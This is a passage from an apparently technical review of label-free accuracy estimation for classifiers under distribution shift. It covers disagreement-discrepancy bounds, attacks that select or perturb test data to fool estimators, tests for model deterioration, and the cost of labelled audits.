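Developers use this training to make a network more accurate on target data, and it may well do so. But if it fails, it also makes the failure harder to detect. A developer who wants to rely on DIS2 should either use the full features or choose another adaptation method.

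### Removing the conflict where the datasets overlap

Mishra and Liu argue that DIS2 is too pessimistic about target inputs that resemble source inputs. Where the datasets overlap, the loss trains the critic both to agree, because the inputs occur in the source data, and to disagree, because they also occur in the target data. If the inputs are equally common in both, either choice gives the same discrepancy, and training can become unstable.

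A small difference in how often one kind of image appears in the source and target data is enough to loosen the bound. Suppose one kind of X-ray makes up 40% of the source data and 50% of the target data. A critic that disagrees with f on all of these images adds 50 − 40 = 10 points to the bound, even if f classifies nearly all of them correctly in the labeled source data.

Mishra and Liu's method, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD), reduces the critic's reward for disagreeing on familiar inputs:

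1. Train a domain classifier, a small network that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs.
2. For each target input, take the domain classifier's probability that it is a target input. This is low for inputs typical of the source data.
3. Train the critic as before, but multiply its disagreement loss on each target input by that probability.

The effect is easiest to calculate with two classes, an exact domain classifier and a critic that can give any answer to each input. DIS2's critic contradicts f on every input that is more common in the target data than in the source data. ODD's critic contradicts f only on inputs that are at least 1.62 times as common. The familiar X-rays above are 1.25 times as common, so ODD's critic agrees with f about them and the extra 10 points disappear.

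ODD also requires the assumption that f's mistakes within the overlap make up no larger a share of the target data than of the source data. This assumption is easy to violate slightly. If f is wrong on 5% of the familiar X-rays in both datasets, those mistakes can make up 2.0% of the source data and 2.5% of the target data. Mishra and Liu expect such differences to be negligible, and they were close to zero in 4,000 simulated datasets. But every simulation used the same rule to generate source and target labels, so the experiment did not test familiar inputs whose labels had changed.

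They then repeated most of Rosenfeld and Garg's benchmark, again with δ = 1%:

| Bound | Coverage | MAE | Coverage, domain-adversarial networks | MAE, domain-adversarial networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIS2, features | 100% | 28.4 points | 100% | 18.9 points |
| DIS2, logits | 98.9% | 15.3 points | 75.0% | 8.8 points |
| ODD, features | 98.9% | 25.4 points | 93.3% | 16.6 points |
| ODD, logits | 93.4% | 11.9 points | 73.3% | 7.4 points |

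On logits, ODD reduced the MAE by more than three points but raised the failure rate from 1.1% to 6.6%. Accepting validity scores above 0.9 was a worse trade-off, giving 88% coverage with an MAE of 13 points. But ODD should fail at most about 1% of the time if its assumptions are true for every shift. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap, which would make the critic agree with f too often. The failures were fairly small, with an average overestimate of 2.9 points.

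ODD helped most where true accuracy was high, probably because the datasets overlapped more, and made little difference where accuracy was low. It therefore helps mainly on mild shifts, where ordinary estimators already work fairly well.

Mishra and Liu also tested one text dataset, CivilComments. They removed the comments that annotators had marked as mentioning Black people, trained a toxicity classifier on the rest, and used the removed comments as the target data. Accuracy fell from about 75% to 65%. DIS2 gave a lower bound of about 58% and ODD about 63%, so both bounds held.

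### Does the bound survive a broken spurious feature?

The bound can still hold when the spurious feature breaks if the critic can also use the invariant feature. The earlier two-feature example, in which u is the strength of the invariant feature, shows the difference this makes. The features agree on 90% of source inputs but on no target inputs. Source error is 2.9%. The table leaves out sampling error.

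| Range of u in the target data | True accuracy | ATC | DIS2, critic sees both features | DIS2, critic sees only f's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 3 | 71.4% | 71.4% | at least 32.9% | at least 65.0% |
| 0.2 to 1 | 0% | 50.0% | at least 0% | at least 50.0% |

A critic with access to both features gives a valid bound in both rows. In the first row, the most damaging critic uses only the spurious feature. It disagrees with f on 71.4% of target inputs and 7.1% of source inputs, so the bound is very loose. In the second row, the most damaging critic uses the invariant feature, which equals the true label. It disagrees with f on every target input and only 2.9% of source inputs, so the bound correctly allows an accuracy of zero.

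A critic given only f's score produces a tighter bound in the first row but a badly wrong one in the second. The score is the sum of the two features, so the critic cannot use the invariant feature on its own. At best it can move the cut-off between the classes, which makes it disagree with f on half of the target inputs. The true labels disagree with f on all of them, so the assumption behind DIS2 is false here.

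Some evidence suggests that the features of real networks contain the information a critic would need. DFR reached a high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by retraining only a network's last layer, so a linear rule on the features can recognise the birds well even against misleading backgrounds. The same may not be true of the logits, because Waterbirds has only two classes.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) studies the harder case in which the spurious feature predicts every source label correctly. Its method trains several models that fit the source labels but differ on unlabelled target data, where the correlation is weaker. It then uses some target labels to choose which model to keep. DIS2 doesn't require this choice, because its bound only needs one of the possible labelling rules to imply at least as large a drop in accuracy as the true rule does. But Rosenfeld and Garg's benchmark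 contains no dataset designed to reverse a spurious feature, so its coverage figures provide little evidence about this case.

ODD's extra assumption is more fragile. Inputs with disagreeing features make up 10% of the source data, so ODD could treat them as part of the overlap. Its assumption would then be false, because f's mistakes on them rise from 2.9% of the source data to 28.6% of the target data in the first row and 100% in the second. A good domain classifier avoids this error. These inputs are at least ten times as common in the target data, so the classifier would give them a target probability of 91% or more, and the critic would keep nearly all of its reward for disagreeing.

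That safeguard disappears if the network's features capture the spurious feature but not the genuine one. Suppose an X-ray network detects only chest tubes and predicts fluid whenever it finds one. In the source data, half the patients have a tube and this rule is right 90% of the time. At a new hospital, 70% have a tube and the rule is right only 10% of the time, both for patients with tubes and for those without.

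| | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| True value | 10% |
| DIS2 | at least 70% |
| ODD | at least 90% |

DIS2's critic disagrees with f on patients with tubes, which adds 70 − 50 = 20 points to the source error of 10%. These patients are only 1.4 times as common as before, so ODD treats them as familiar and removes those 20 points. Both bounds are invalid because the network represents the images much as before, while their correct labels have changed. In the classical bound, λ would account for this change. The best single rule for both hospitals is to predict that nobody has fluid, which is wrong for 50% of source patients and 34% of target patients, so λ is 50 + 34 = 84 points, but calculating the 34% requires labels from the new hospital.

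## Can test data be chosen to defeat the estimator itself?

Anyone who can choose which inputs go into a test set can make most label-free estimators report 100% accuracy for a classifier that gets every one of those inputs wrong. They can do this by collecting inputs that the classifier already gets wrong but the estimator counts as correct. An ordinary adversarial attack instead alters inputs to make the classifier fail, and misleads the estimator only as a side effect. Filtering and routine decisions about which cases reach the classifier can have the same effect as malicious selection.

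### Selecting mistakes that the estimator misses

If two models each misclassify 1,000 of 10,000 inputs in a two-class task and disagree on 1,000 inputs, the disagreement estimate is 10% error, which is exactly right. As with the two X-ray classifiers earlier, an exact estimate means the models share half of their mistakes, so both are wrong on 500 inputs.

A test set made up of those 500 inputs shows full agreement and zero accuracy. Other selections are possible too:

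| Chosen test set | Inputs | Disagreement estimate of accuracy | Classifier's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Mistakes that both models make | 500 | 100% | 0% |
| 450 of those mistakes, plus 50 inputs that only the second model gets right | 500 | 90% | 0% |
| All of the classifier's mistakes | 1,000 | 50% | 0% |

The selection in the third row is the hardest to notice, because its disagreement rate is the same as for the full data.

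ATC has the same weakness. If the classifier is right on 90% of source data, ATC's threshold puts 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs below it. Suppose 600 of these are mistakes and 400 are correct answers. The other 400 mistakes then lie above the threshold, and a test set of those 400 mistakes gets an ATC estimate of 100% when the true accuracy is zero. Such mistakes exist unless every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one. If both models make 300 of those 400 mistakes, a test set of those 300 defeats both ATC and the disagreement estimate.

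COT is no safer. It lowers AC's estimate when the predicted class proportions differ from those in the source data, but someone choosing the test data can make the proportions match if they have enough misclassified examples to pick from.

Rosenfeld and Garg's worst-case bound is harder to defeat, because its critic can use whatever the chosen inputs have in common. But someone can choose only misclassified inputs that look like ordinary source inputs. The critic then can't find a large discrepancy, as with domain-adversarial training. Apart from its sampling term, the bound stays close to the source error, although the true error is 100%.

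### Filters and selection effects

Filtering test questions can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If the test's developers remove the questions it answered correctly, its confidence on the remaining 200 is still 80%, but its accuracy is zero.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert-level questions for language models, used a filter of this kind, meant to remove questions that existing models could answer. The paper describes the low scores as "partially by design". Scores were still above zero, partly because a model can answer the same question differently on another attempt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that all scores on the test were below 30% at that time and that most models had a calibration error above 70%. When accuracy is that low, underconfidence alone can't produce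 such a large error, so these models must have been confident in many wrong answers. The figures don't show how much of this overconfidence the filter caused, because they include no comparison with unfiltered questions.

Filtering test data for one model's mistakes also affects other models that make the same mistakes. This helps explain why ATC and DoC's estimates were so far off in Roschewitz and Glocker's tests on photographs that had fooled a classifier, even though nobody had altered the photographs or tried to mislead an estimator.

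Routine safety measures can have a milder effect. Suppose a hospital sends a radiologist every X-ray on which its two models disagree, and estimates the classifier's accuracy on the rest. In the example above, the models agree on all 9,000 remaining inputs, so the disagreement estimate is 100%. The true accuracy is 94.4%, because the 500 mistakes that both models make remain. If the hospital instead sends the radiologist the inputs below ATC's threshold, ATC estimates 100% on the rest and the true accuracy is 95.6%.

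No published experiment seems to have selected unaltered inputs to defeat a label-free accuracy estimator. The closest case is *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019), which considers a decision-maker who publishes a sample of real decisions as evidence of treating groups fairly. Their algorithm chooses a sample that looks fair even if the decisions as a whole are not. They found, in theory and in experiments, that this fraud is difficult to detect.

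### Critics that miss the worst case

The bound can also fail because of how developers train the critic. The critic should maximise the disagreement discrepancy, but that is a difference between two counts, which gradient-based training can't optimise directly, so developers minimise a smooth loss instead. Such a loss is Bayes consistent if minimising it perfectly, with unlimited data and a fully flexible critic, also maximises the true discrepancy. Marchant and colleagues proved that Rosenfeld and Garg's loss is not Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes.

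The problem appears on a single input x. Let r = pₛ(x)/pₜ(x), which is below 1 when the input is more common in the target data. To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with the classifier f whenever r is below 1. Let K be the number of classes and u the lead of f's class over every other class in the critic's scores. Apart from a constant factor, the training loss on this input is

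r · log(1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵘ) + log(1 + eᵘ)

The first term rewards agreement and the second rewards disagreement. When the critic is undecided (u = 0), the first term pushes u up with strength r(K − 1)/K, and the second pushes it down with strength ½. The critic therefore ends up agreeing with f whenever

r > K / (2K − 2)

With two classes this limit is 1, as it should be. With ten classes it is 0.56, so the critic wrongly agrees with f on inputs that are up to 1.8 times as common in the target data as in the source data. This factor of 1.8 rises toward 2 as the number of classes grows.

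Suppose there are ten classes, and one kind of image makes up 12% of the source data and 20% of the target data. The classifier f is wrong on all of these images and right on everything else. Here r is 0.6, so the trained critic agrees with f on these images and on all the others. The discrepancy is therefore zero and the error bound is 12%, but the true error is 20%. The best critic would disagree with f on these images, which would add 20 − 12 = 8 points and raise the bound to the true error of 20%.

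Marchant and colleagues found the same flaw in the loss that Mishra and Liu use for ODD, and a larger flaw in a loss others had proposed for detecting harmful shifts. With ten classes, a critic trained on the second loss may disagree only on inputs more than nine times as common in the target data as in the source data.

Their corrected loss for disagreement is

−log(1 − critic's probability for f's class)

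This mirrors the loss for agreement, which is −log of the same probability. The two losses together are smallest when the critic gives f's class a probability of r/(1 + r). That probability is below 50% exactly when the critic should disagree.

Marchant and colleagues conclude that the corrected loss is Bayes consistent, but their proof overlooks a case with three or more classes. With ten classes and r at 0.6, the critic minimises the loss by giving f's class a probability of 37.5%. If the other nine classes share the rest evenly, each gets about 7%, so f's class is still the critic's top choice and the critic agrees with f. One remedy is to count the critic as disagreeing whenever it gives f's class a probability below 50%, and to use the most probable of the other classes as its answer.

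The corrected loss still worked better in practice. Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shifts and models, and the corrected loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. For domain-adversarial networks, it reduced the number of invalid bounds from 13 to 6. But with both losses, the bound failed more often than it should have when the permitted failure rate was small. The corrected loss also helped to detect harmful shifts in heart-disease data with five classes. With ten target patients, the test ranked a harmful shift above a harmless sample 91% of the time, compared with 82% for the older shift-detection loss.

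### An attack on the worst-case bound

Marchant and colleagues then attacked the bound directly. They call their target data "adversarially chosen", but they altered images instead of selecting them. The attack tries to make the following difference as small as possible, and succeeds if it becomes negative:

bound on the error − true error

The attacker therefore wants the classifier to be wrong and the critic to agree with it. The attack repeats two steps 20 times:

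1. Alter some of the target test images so that the classifier moves away from the true label and the critic moves towards the classifier's answer.
2. Alter some of the target images used to train the critic in the same way, then train the critic further on them.

No pixel value changes by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker needs the true labels, access to the classifier's and critic's gradients, and control over the critic's training images.

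The experiment used nine datasets, eight of them from Rosenfeld and Garg's benchmark, and networks trained only on labelled source data. For each bound, the researchers trained 30 linear critics on the network's logits and kept the best. They altered none, an eighth, a quarter or half of the images. The table shows selected results in percent, with the bounds computed after half of the images were altered.

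| Target data | True error, no attack | True error, half altered | Bound, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 9.3 | 35.7 | 20.2 | 28.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with frost | 16.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 51.9 |
| Entity-13, novel subpopulations | 46.5 | 69.7 | 44.9 | 47.0 |
| Living-17, novel subpopulations | 69.5 | 83.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 47.1 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 92.5 |
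| Product photographs to art | 45.7 | 62.1 | 100 | 100 |

On CIFAR-10.1, the true error nearly quadrupled, but the bounds stayed close to their pre-attack values of 19.4% and 28.7%. On Living-17, the bound from the older loss fell by 10 points while the true error rose by 14 points.

Marchant and colleagues list results for 17 shifts. Altering a quarter of the images made the bound fail on six shifts with the older loss and two with the corrected one. Altering half made it fail on more than half of the shifts with the older loss and about a quarter with the corrected one. Without any attack, the bound failed on one shift with the corrected loss and none with the older one. Each result comes from a single run with several sources of randomness, so small differences mean little.

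The record of the corrected loss also looks better than it is. On seven of the 17 shifts, including all those from CIFAR-100 and from product photographs, its bound allowed 100% error even before the attack, so the bound couldn't fail and gave no information about the classifier.

A stronger attack may be possible. On CIFAR-10.1, Marchant and colleagues' attack left only about 62% of the altered images with wrong answers, whereas Yu and colleagues' attack, at half the size, made nearly every answer wrong. Marchant and colleagues' attack had a harder task because it also had to keep the critic in agreement. But it may not have been well tuned, since its steps were twice as large as the total change it could make.

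Training the critic better can't fully solve this problem. It helps the critic find the largest discrepancy available to it, but the bound also assumes that the true labels don't imply a larger one. An attacker can break that assumption by giving wrongly classified images the same kind of logits as correctly classified ones.

### Changing confidence but not accuracy

Attackers can also mislead an estimator without causing any classification errors. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) altered images to change a classifier's confidence while keeping its predicted classes the same. The table gives the results for a network with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The attacks needed only the network's outputs, not its gradients. The DoC column treats the unaltered images as source data.

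| Attack | True accuracy | Mean confidence (AC) | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 91.6% | 88.1% |
| Raise confidence everywhere | 88.1% | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| Lower confidence everywhere | 88.1% | 46.5% | 43.0% |
| Raise it for wrong answers, lower it for right ones | 88.1% | 50.2% | 46.7% |

The overestimates are small because the network was already accurate. If a classifier is right only 40% of the time, the same kind of attack could raise AC to as much as 60 points above the true accuracy.

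An attacker can raise confidence everywhere without labels, simply by strengthening whatever the classifier already predicts. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) points out that this makes such attacks attractive to people without expertise in the subject, such as someone who alters medical data but cannot make a diagnosis.

These attacks are also harder to detect than ordinary ones. One detector that Obadinma and colleagues tested was 98% accurate on ordinary attacks that used only the network's outputs, but 50.5% accurate, no better than guessing, on the version that raises confidence. Its accuracy was 90% when the attack used gradients. Averaging two networks with different architectures gave only partial protection. An attack designed to lower one network's confidence reduced the pair's mean confidence from 92% to between 64% and 71%.

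The attack in the last row of the table can do more harm than its effect on the overall estimate suggests. It reverses the ranking of answers by confidence, so an analyst who kept only the confident answers would be selecting the mistakes. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, tested such an attack on ImageNet. It moves correctly classified images closer to the boundary between classes and misclassified ones further away, without moving any across it. One network's accuracy stayed at 76.01%, but its error rate on its most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off, rose from 7% to 44%. No pixel changed by more than about 1 on the scale of 0 to 255. For another network, nearly all of the most confident 20% of answers were wrong when the attacker had full access to it.

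The attacker needs some idea of which answers are wrong, but a rough guess can be enough. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four models that answer questions about images, requiring every answer to stay identical, character for character. With the true labels, they made confidence rank wrong answers above right ones in 83 of 84 combinations of model, benchmark and confidence measure. For two of the measures, they also tried an attack without labels, which treats confident answers as right and unconfident ones as wrong. It made the ranking worse than chance on all 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

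### What a chooser needs, and how to take it away

Selecting mistakes requires a pool of inputs and a way to recognise the mistakes, such as the true labels or a more accurate model. A supplier of test data may well have both when the analyst has neither. The analyst's most direct safeguard is to draw the test set at random from all the inputs the classifier will face. Random sampling also removes the effect of unintended filters, and it is the basis for the labelled audits in the next section. The work on faked fairness suggests that inspecting a test set someone else chose is a weaker defence.

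If the analyst can't control the sampling, keeping the estimator secret helps somewhat. Someone choosing test data who knows the classifier's 1,000 mistakes but not the second model can't pick out the 500 that both models make. On a test set of all 1,000, the disagreement method estimates 50% accuracy, and ATC estimates 40% if 400 of the mistakes lie above its threshold. Both estimates are still far above the true accuracy of zero, but low enough to prompt an investigation.

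Known filters are easier to correct for. The hospital that sends away every X-ray on which its models disagree can apply the same rule to its labelled source data. It would find that the classifier is right on 94.4% of the remaining images and could use that figure in place of the 100% estimate. The correction assumes that the models share mistakes at the same rate on the new images as on the source data.

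Attackers can alter inputs only if they can change the data before they reach the classifier. Collecting images directly from the scanner and preventing later changes blocks this. Limiting access to the model also helps, but only while the limits hold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried taking confidence from a separate model that checks the answers. This confidence remained useful when the attacker could not reach the separate model, became less reliable when the attacker could query it, and failed as badly as the original model's own confidence when the attacker had its gradients. The *Aries* paper (2022), which estimates accuracy without labels from distances to the boundary between classes, acknowledges that an attacker could manipulate those distances and calls defending against such attacks an open problem.

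None of these measures protects against the classifier's owner, who can change the model itself. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that an owner can build a network whose confidence is arbitrarily wrong in a chosen region of inputs while its predicted classes stay the same. An audit that checks only accuracy would miss the manipulation. Detecting it requires labelled examples from the affected region, so that the auditor can compare the classifier's confidence with its accuracy there.

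## What can such estimates be used for when errors are costly?

Analysts can use label-free estimates to spot that a classifier may have got worse and to decide where to check first, but not to show that a classifier is safe to run. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary check, and a wrong ranking leads analysts to check the wrong places. But if they wrongly conclude from an estimate that the classifier is safe, they have no reason to check, and the mistake may stay hidden until it has done harm.

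### Alarms

An estimate can work as an alarm if it falls when accuracy falls, even if it falls by less. The estimates on chest X-rays with artificial white bars did this. Low estimates are also more informative than high ones, because most estimators tend to overestimate accuracy. A hospital that needs 85% accuracy has good reason to investigate if AC is 70%, but an AC of 90% should reassure it very little.

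Some low accuracy estimates are false alarms. Yu and colleagues ranked the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 by how often a network misclassified them, then divided the ordinary test images into five sets of 20 classes, from hardest to easiest. Only the mix of classes differed between the sets, but projection norm typically overestimated the error and did worse than the other methods. A hospital that relied on projection norm might investigate its model only because the season had changed its patients' mix of illnesses.

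False alarms also add up. If 20 hospitals each run a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate, together they should expect one false alarm a week when nothing has changed. Staff who investigate about 50 of these a year may stop taking alarms seriously.

### Rankings

A ranking can be right even when every estimate in it is wrong. If the estimates for all 20 hospitals are 15 points too high, the hospital with the lowest estimate is still the one that most needs attention. Yu and colleagues measured how well each method ranked test sets by a network's true error, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking:

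| Test sets | AC | ATC | Disagreement | Projection norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 images | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Collections of sentence pairs | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The rankings were almost perfect when the test sets differed in the kind and severity of image corruption. They were much less accurate for sentence pairs, where a shortcut that the networks might have learned failed in some collections but not in others. Rankings fail badly when one site has a problem that the estimator cannot detect. In Yu and colleagues' adversarial test, ATC ranked images that the network almost always got wrong above clean ones.

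An analyst can guard against hidden failures at highly ranked hospitals by labeling some images from every hospital. With 1,000 labels for 20 hospitals, the analyst might use 25 on each and the other 500 on the five with the lowest estimates. Suppose the classifier is right on only 40% of images from the top-ranked hospital. The chance that it classifies 18 or more of the 25 labeled images correctly is about 1 in 800, so even this small sample would almost certainly reveal the problem.

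### Tests for deterioration

Some methods ask only whether a classifier has got worse, which is an easier question than how accurate it is. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, introduced a test called Detectron, which uses critics much as Rosenfeld and Garg's bound does:

1. Train up to five critics in turn to agree with the classifier on its training data and disagree with it on a small batch of target inputs. Each new critic works on the inputs where the earlier ones still agree with the classifier.
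2. Record the share of the batch on which at least one critic disagrees.
3. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of unseen source inputs.
4. Raise an alarm if the share for the target batch is higher than 95% of the shares for the source batches.

A second version compares the uncertainty of the combined predictions of the classifier and its critics. Both versions train the critics with the shift-detection loss that Marchant and colleagues later found flawed when there are more than two classes.

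*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a test that needs less computation. D3M trains the network's last layer to produce a range of plausible scores for each input. It then draws many sets of predictions from that range, finds the set that disagrees most with the network's usual predictions, and compares that disagreement with the values obtained the same way on source batches. A hospital can therefore run the test without retraining anything or storing the original patients' data.

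The table shows how often each test raised an alarm, in percent, on three shifts that lowered accuracy.

| Test | Heart disease, 10 patients | Heart disease, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Tissue images, 10 | Tissue images, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 24 | 82 | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| Detectron, uncertainty | 45 | 100 | 35 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| D3M | 38 | 69 | 40 | 74 | 89 | 99 |

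With only ten unlabelled inputs, the tests missed most of the failures on two of the three shifts, though detecting any at all from so few inputs is impressive. D3M's results also varied widely between training runs. The comparison favours D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, while Ginsberg and colleagues obtained Detectron's figures at 5%.

Since all three shifts lowered accuracy, these results do not show how often the tests flag harmless shifts. That rate also depends on what counts as harmless. Zhou and colleagues treated CIFAR-10.1 as a harmless shift that a good test should ignore, while these two papers count ignoring it as a missed detection. An analyst therefore has to decide in advance how large a fall in accuracy is acceptable.

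Nguyen and colleagues tested a harmless shift with models that use hospital records to predict whether patients will die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy fell and all the tests they compared detected it.

Their theory gives less support than these results. It assumes that the correct labelling rule does not change. Let κ limit how much the probability of any set of inputs can change between source and target, and let ε be the classifier's source error. Nguyen and colleagues show that a critic's disagreement proves a fall in accuracy if

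rise in disagreement ≥ 2(κ + ε)

But the inputs on which the critic disagrees form a set whose probability can change by at most κ, so no real shift can satisfy this condition. The theory therefore doesn't establish that accuracy has fallen when an alarm is raised, but the alarm is still a reason to check. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that hospital staff review the alarms and decide whether to audit or retrain the model.

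Repeating a test every week raises the overall chance of a false alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that limits this chance over the whole period of monitoring. A second model predicts the classifier's errors, and a threshold on its predictions is chosen to pick out likely large errors in labelled source data. The test raises an alarm when the share of inputs with predicted errors above the threshold rises far enough. The guarantee assumes that predicted errors for inputs the classifier handles well do not exceed the threshold more often than before.

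On artificial shifts, the test found 83% of the harmful cases that a version with true labels found, and 11% of its alarms were false. For income classifiers trained on each state's US census data and applied to other states and years, only 2% of the alarms were false, but the test missed about half of the harmful shifts. An alarm from such a test is useful, but the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

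### Why a passed test is not an assurance

The suitability filter, which Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, introduced, comes closest to offering an assurance. It assumes that the classifier has become worse by more than an acceptable margin unless the data show otherwise:

1. Compute 12 measures of the classifier's outputs for each input, such as its confidence and the gap between its two highest scores.
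2. Use labelled source data to learn how these measures relate to the probability that an answer is correct.
3. Average the estimated probabilities over the target data and over a source test set.
4. Report "suitable" if a statistical test shows that the target average is not below the source average by more than the margin. Otherwise report "inconclusive".

In nearly 29,000 tests on satellite images, the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 3 points about 8,400 times, and the filter never approved the classifier in those cases. It approved more than 80% of the classifiers whose accuracy rose by more than 3 points. But these shifts are fairly mild, and ATC's estimates are also off by only about 3 points on them.

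The statistical test allows for random error in a finite sample but not for systematic error in the estimated probabilities. In the linear example, where new variation lowers accuracy to 50% without changing the classifier's outputs, the filter's averages would also stay the same. With any positive margin, more target data would only make the filter more likely to approve the classifier.

Pouget and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible unless the probabilities are close to calibrated on the target data. They suggest correcting the margin with a small labelled target sample:

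new margin = old margin + overestimate on source data − overestimate on target data

If the old margin is 5 points and the filter overestimates target accuracy by 8 points but is exact on source data, the new margin is −3. To pass, the target data must then have an estimated accuracy at least 3 points higher than the source data. The correction works, but it requires labels that would also let the analyst measure accuracy directly.

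Pouget and colleagues exclude label shift and deliberately misleading data. They also say that the filter addresses average performance, so it does not cover safety-critical uses in which each case matters. Worst-case bounds offer more protection, but they too depend on an assumption that can be confirmed only with target labels.

### What a random labelled sample adds

A random sample of labelled target data supports an assurance because its accuracy does not depend on the kind of shift. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of n sampled inputs that the classifier gets right is, with at least 95% probability, within

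√( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy. This is 13.6 points for 100 labels and 4.3 points for 1,000. The margin is also cautious for accurate classifiers. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the usual approximation gives a margin of about 1.9 points.

We can compare label-free estimates with labeling a random sample by asking how many labels would give the same average error. Sampling is hardest when the classifier is right half the time. In that case, the average error is about 40/√n points with n labels, and 50 points with a single label. The table applies this comparison to results from Garg and colleagues and, in the last row, Roschewitz and Glocker.

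| Shift | Estimator | MAE | Random labels with a similar error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to re-collected and drawn images | ATC (entropy) | 0.8 points | 2,500 |
| Satellite images from later years and other regions | ATC | 2.7 points | 220 |
| Living-17, novel subpopulations | ATC (entropy) | 11.4 points | 12 |
| Nonliving-26, novel subpopulations | AC | 29.9 points | 2 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | ATC | 49.5 points | 1 |

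A label-free estimate can thus be worth thousands of labels or only one, and without labels the analyst cannot tell which.

The audit sample must be random, because a chosen test set can leave out any number of mistakes. The labels must also be correct. If radiologists mislabel 5% of the images, the measured accuracy can be off by 5 points however large the sample is. An audit also covers only the period the sample came from, and it may measure accuracy poorly for small groups. At a clinic where 2% of patients are children, 1,000 random labels include about 20 children, which is enough to estimate the accuracy for children only to within 30 points.

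### How many labels to buy

The right number of labels depends on the cost of labeling and the cost of a failure. Suppose a classifier will classify 10,000 X-rays before its next review. It is normally 90% accurate, but there is a 5% chance that its accuracy has dropped to 70%. If the drop goes unnoticed, it will cause 2,000 additional mistakes, which at $500 each will cost $1 million.

The hospital labels n random images at $20 each and suspends the classifier if it gets fewer than 80% of them right. Suspending a working classifier by mistake costs $50,000. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of a wrong decision is at most exp(−2n × 0.1²) = exp(−0.02n), whether or not the classifier has failed. Leaving out the cost of replacing a classifier that really has failed, the expected cost is at most

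20n + (5% × 1,000,000 + 95% × 50,000) · exp(−0.02n)

This is lowest at 229 labels. The next table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Labels to buy | Expected cost with labels | Expected cost with no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 229 | $5,600 | $50,000 |
| Each mistake costs ten times as much | 315 | $7,300 | $500,000 |
| Each label costs ten times as much | 114 | $32,800 | $50,000 |
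| Accuracy may have dropped only to 80%, and the cut-off is 85% | 579 | $15,600 | $25,000 |

If mistakes are ten times as harmful, only 86 more labels are needed, because the chance of a wrong decision shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. Detecting a smaller drop in accuracy requires many more labels, even though a smaller drop does less harm.

In the same example, suppose a label-free alarm goes off for 10% of working classifiers and 90% of failed ones. If it doesn't go off, the chance of a failure falls from 5% to 0.6%. Skipping the audit then has an expected cost of about $5,800, hardly more than the $5,000 expected cost with an audit. But if the alarm detects only half of all failures, the chance of failure after no alarm is still 2.8%, and the expected cost is $28,400 without an audit and $5,300 with one. The hospital should therefore skip the audit only if it knows that the alarm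 detects nearly every kind of failure, and detection rates vary too much between shifts to assume that.

### Making each label count

Label-free methods can also reduce the number of labels an audit needs. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, use the classifier's scores to decide which inputs to label. They divide the inputs into groups and sample each group in proportion to its size. Within a group, they are more likely to pick inputs that the classifier probably got wrong, and they correct for this with weights:

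estimated error = sum over groups of (group's share) × (mean of weight × mistake)

A mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. An input with twice the usual chance of selection gets a weight of ½, and one with a tenth of the usual chance gets 10. As long as every input has some chance of selection, the estimate is right on average even if the scores are misleading. Misleading scores only make it noisier, because mistakes that are rarely sampled then get large weights.

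The method helps most when mistakes are rare. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong on 1% of images, 100 labels chosen by the method were as informative as about 900 random ones. On four other datasets, each chosen label was as informative as 1.4 to 2.2 random ones in the settings the paper highlights.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels that another model predicts. In its simplest form, their estimate is

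error = predicted error on unlabelled data + (true error − predicted error on labelled data)

Suppose a second model disagrees with an X-ray classifier on 8% of 10,000 unlabelled images. On 200 labelled images, the two models disagree on 8.5%, but the classifier is wrong on 20%. The estimated error on the unlabelled images is then 8 + (20 − 8.5) = 19.5%. Adding the gap measured on the labelled images corrects for mistakes that both models make, which the disagreement rate alone would miss.

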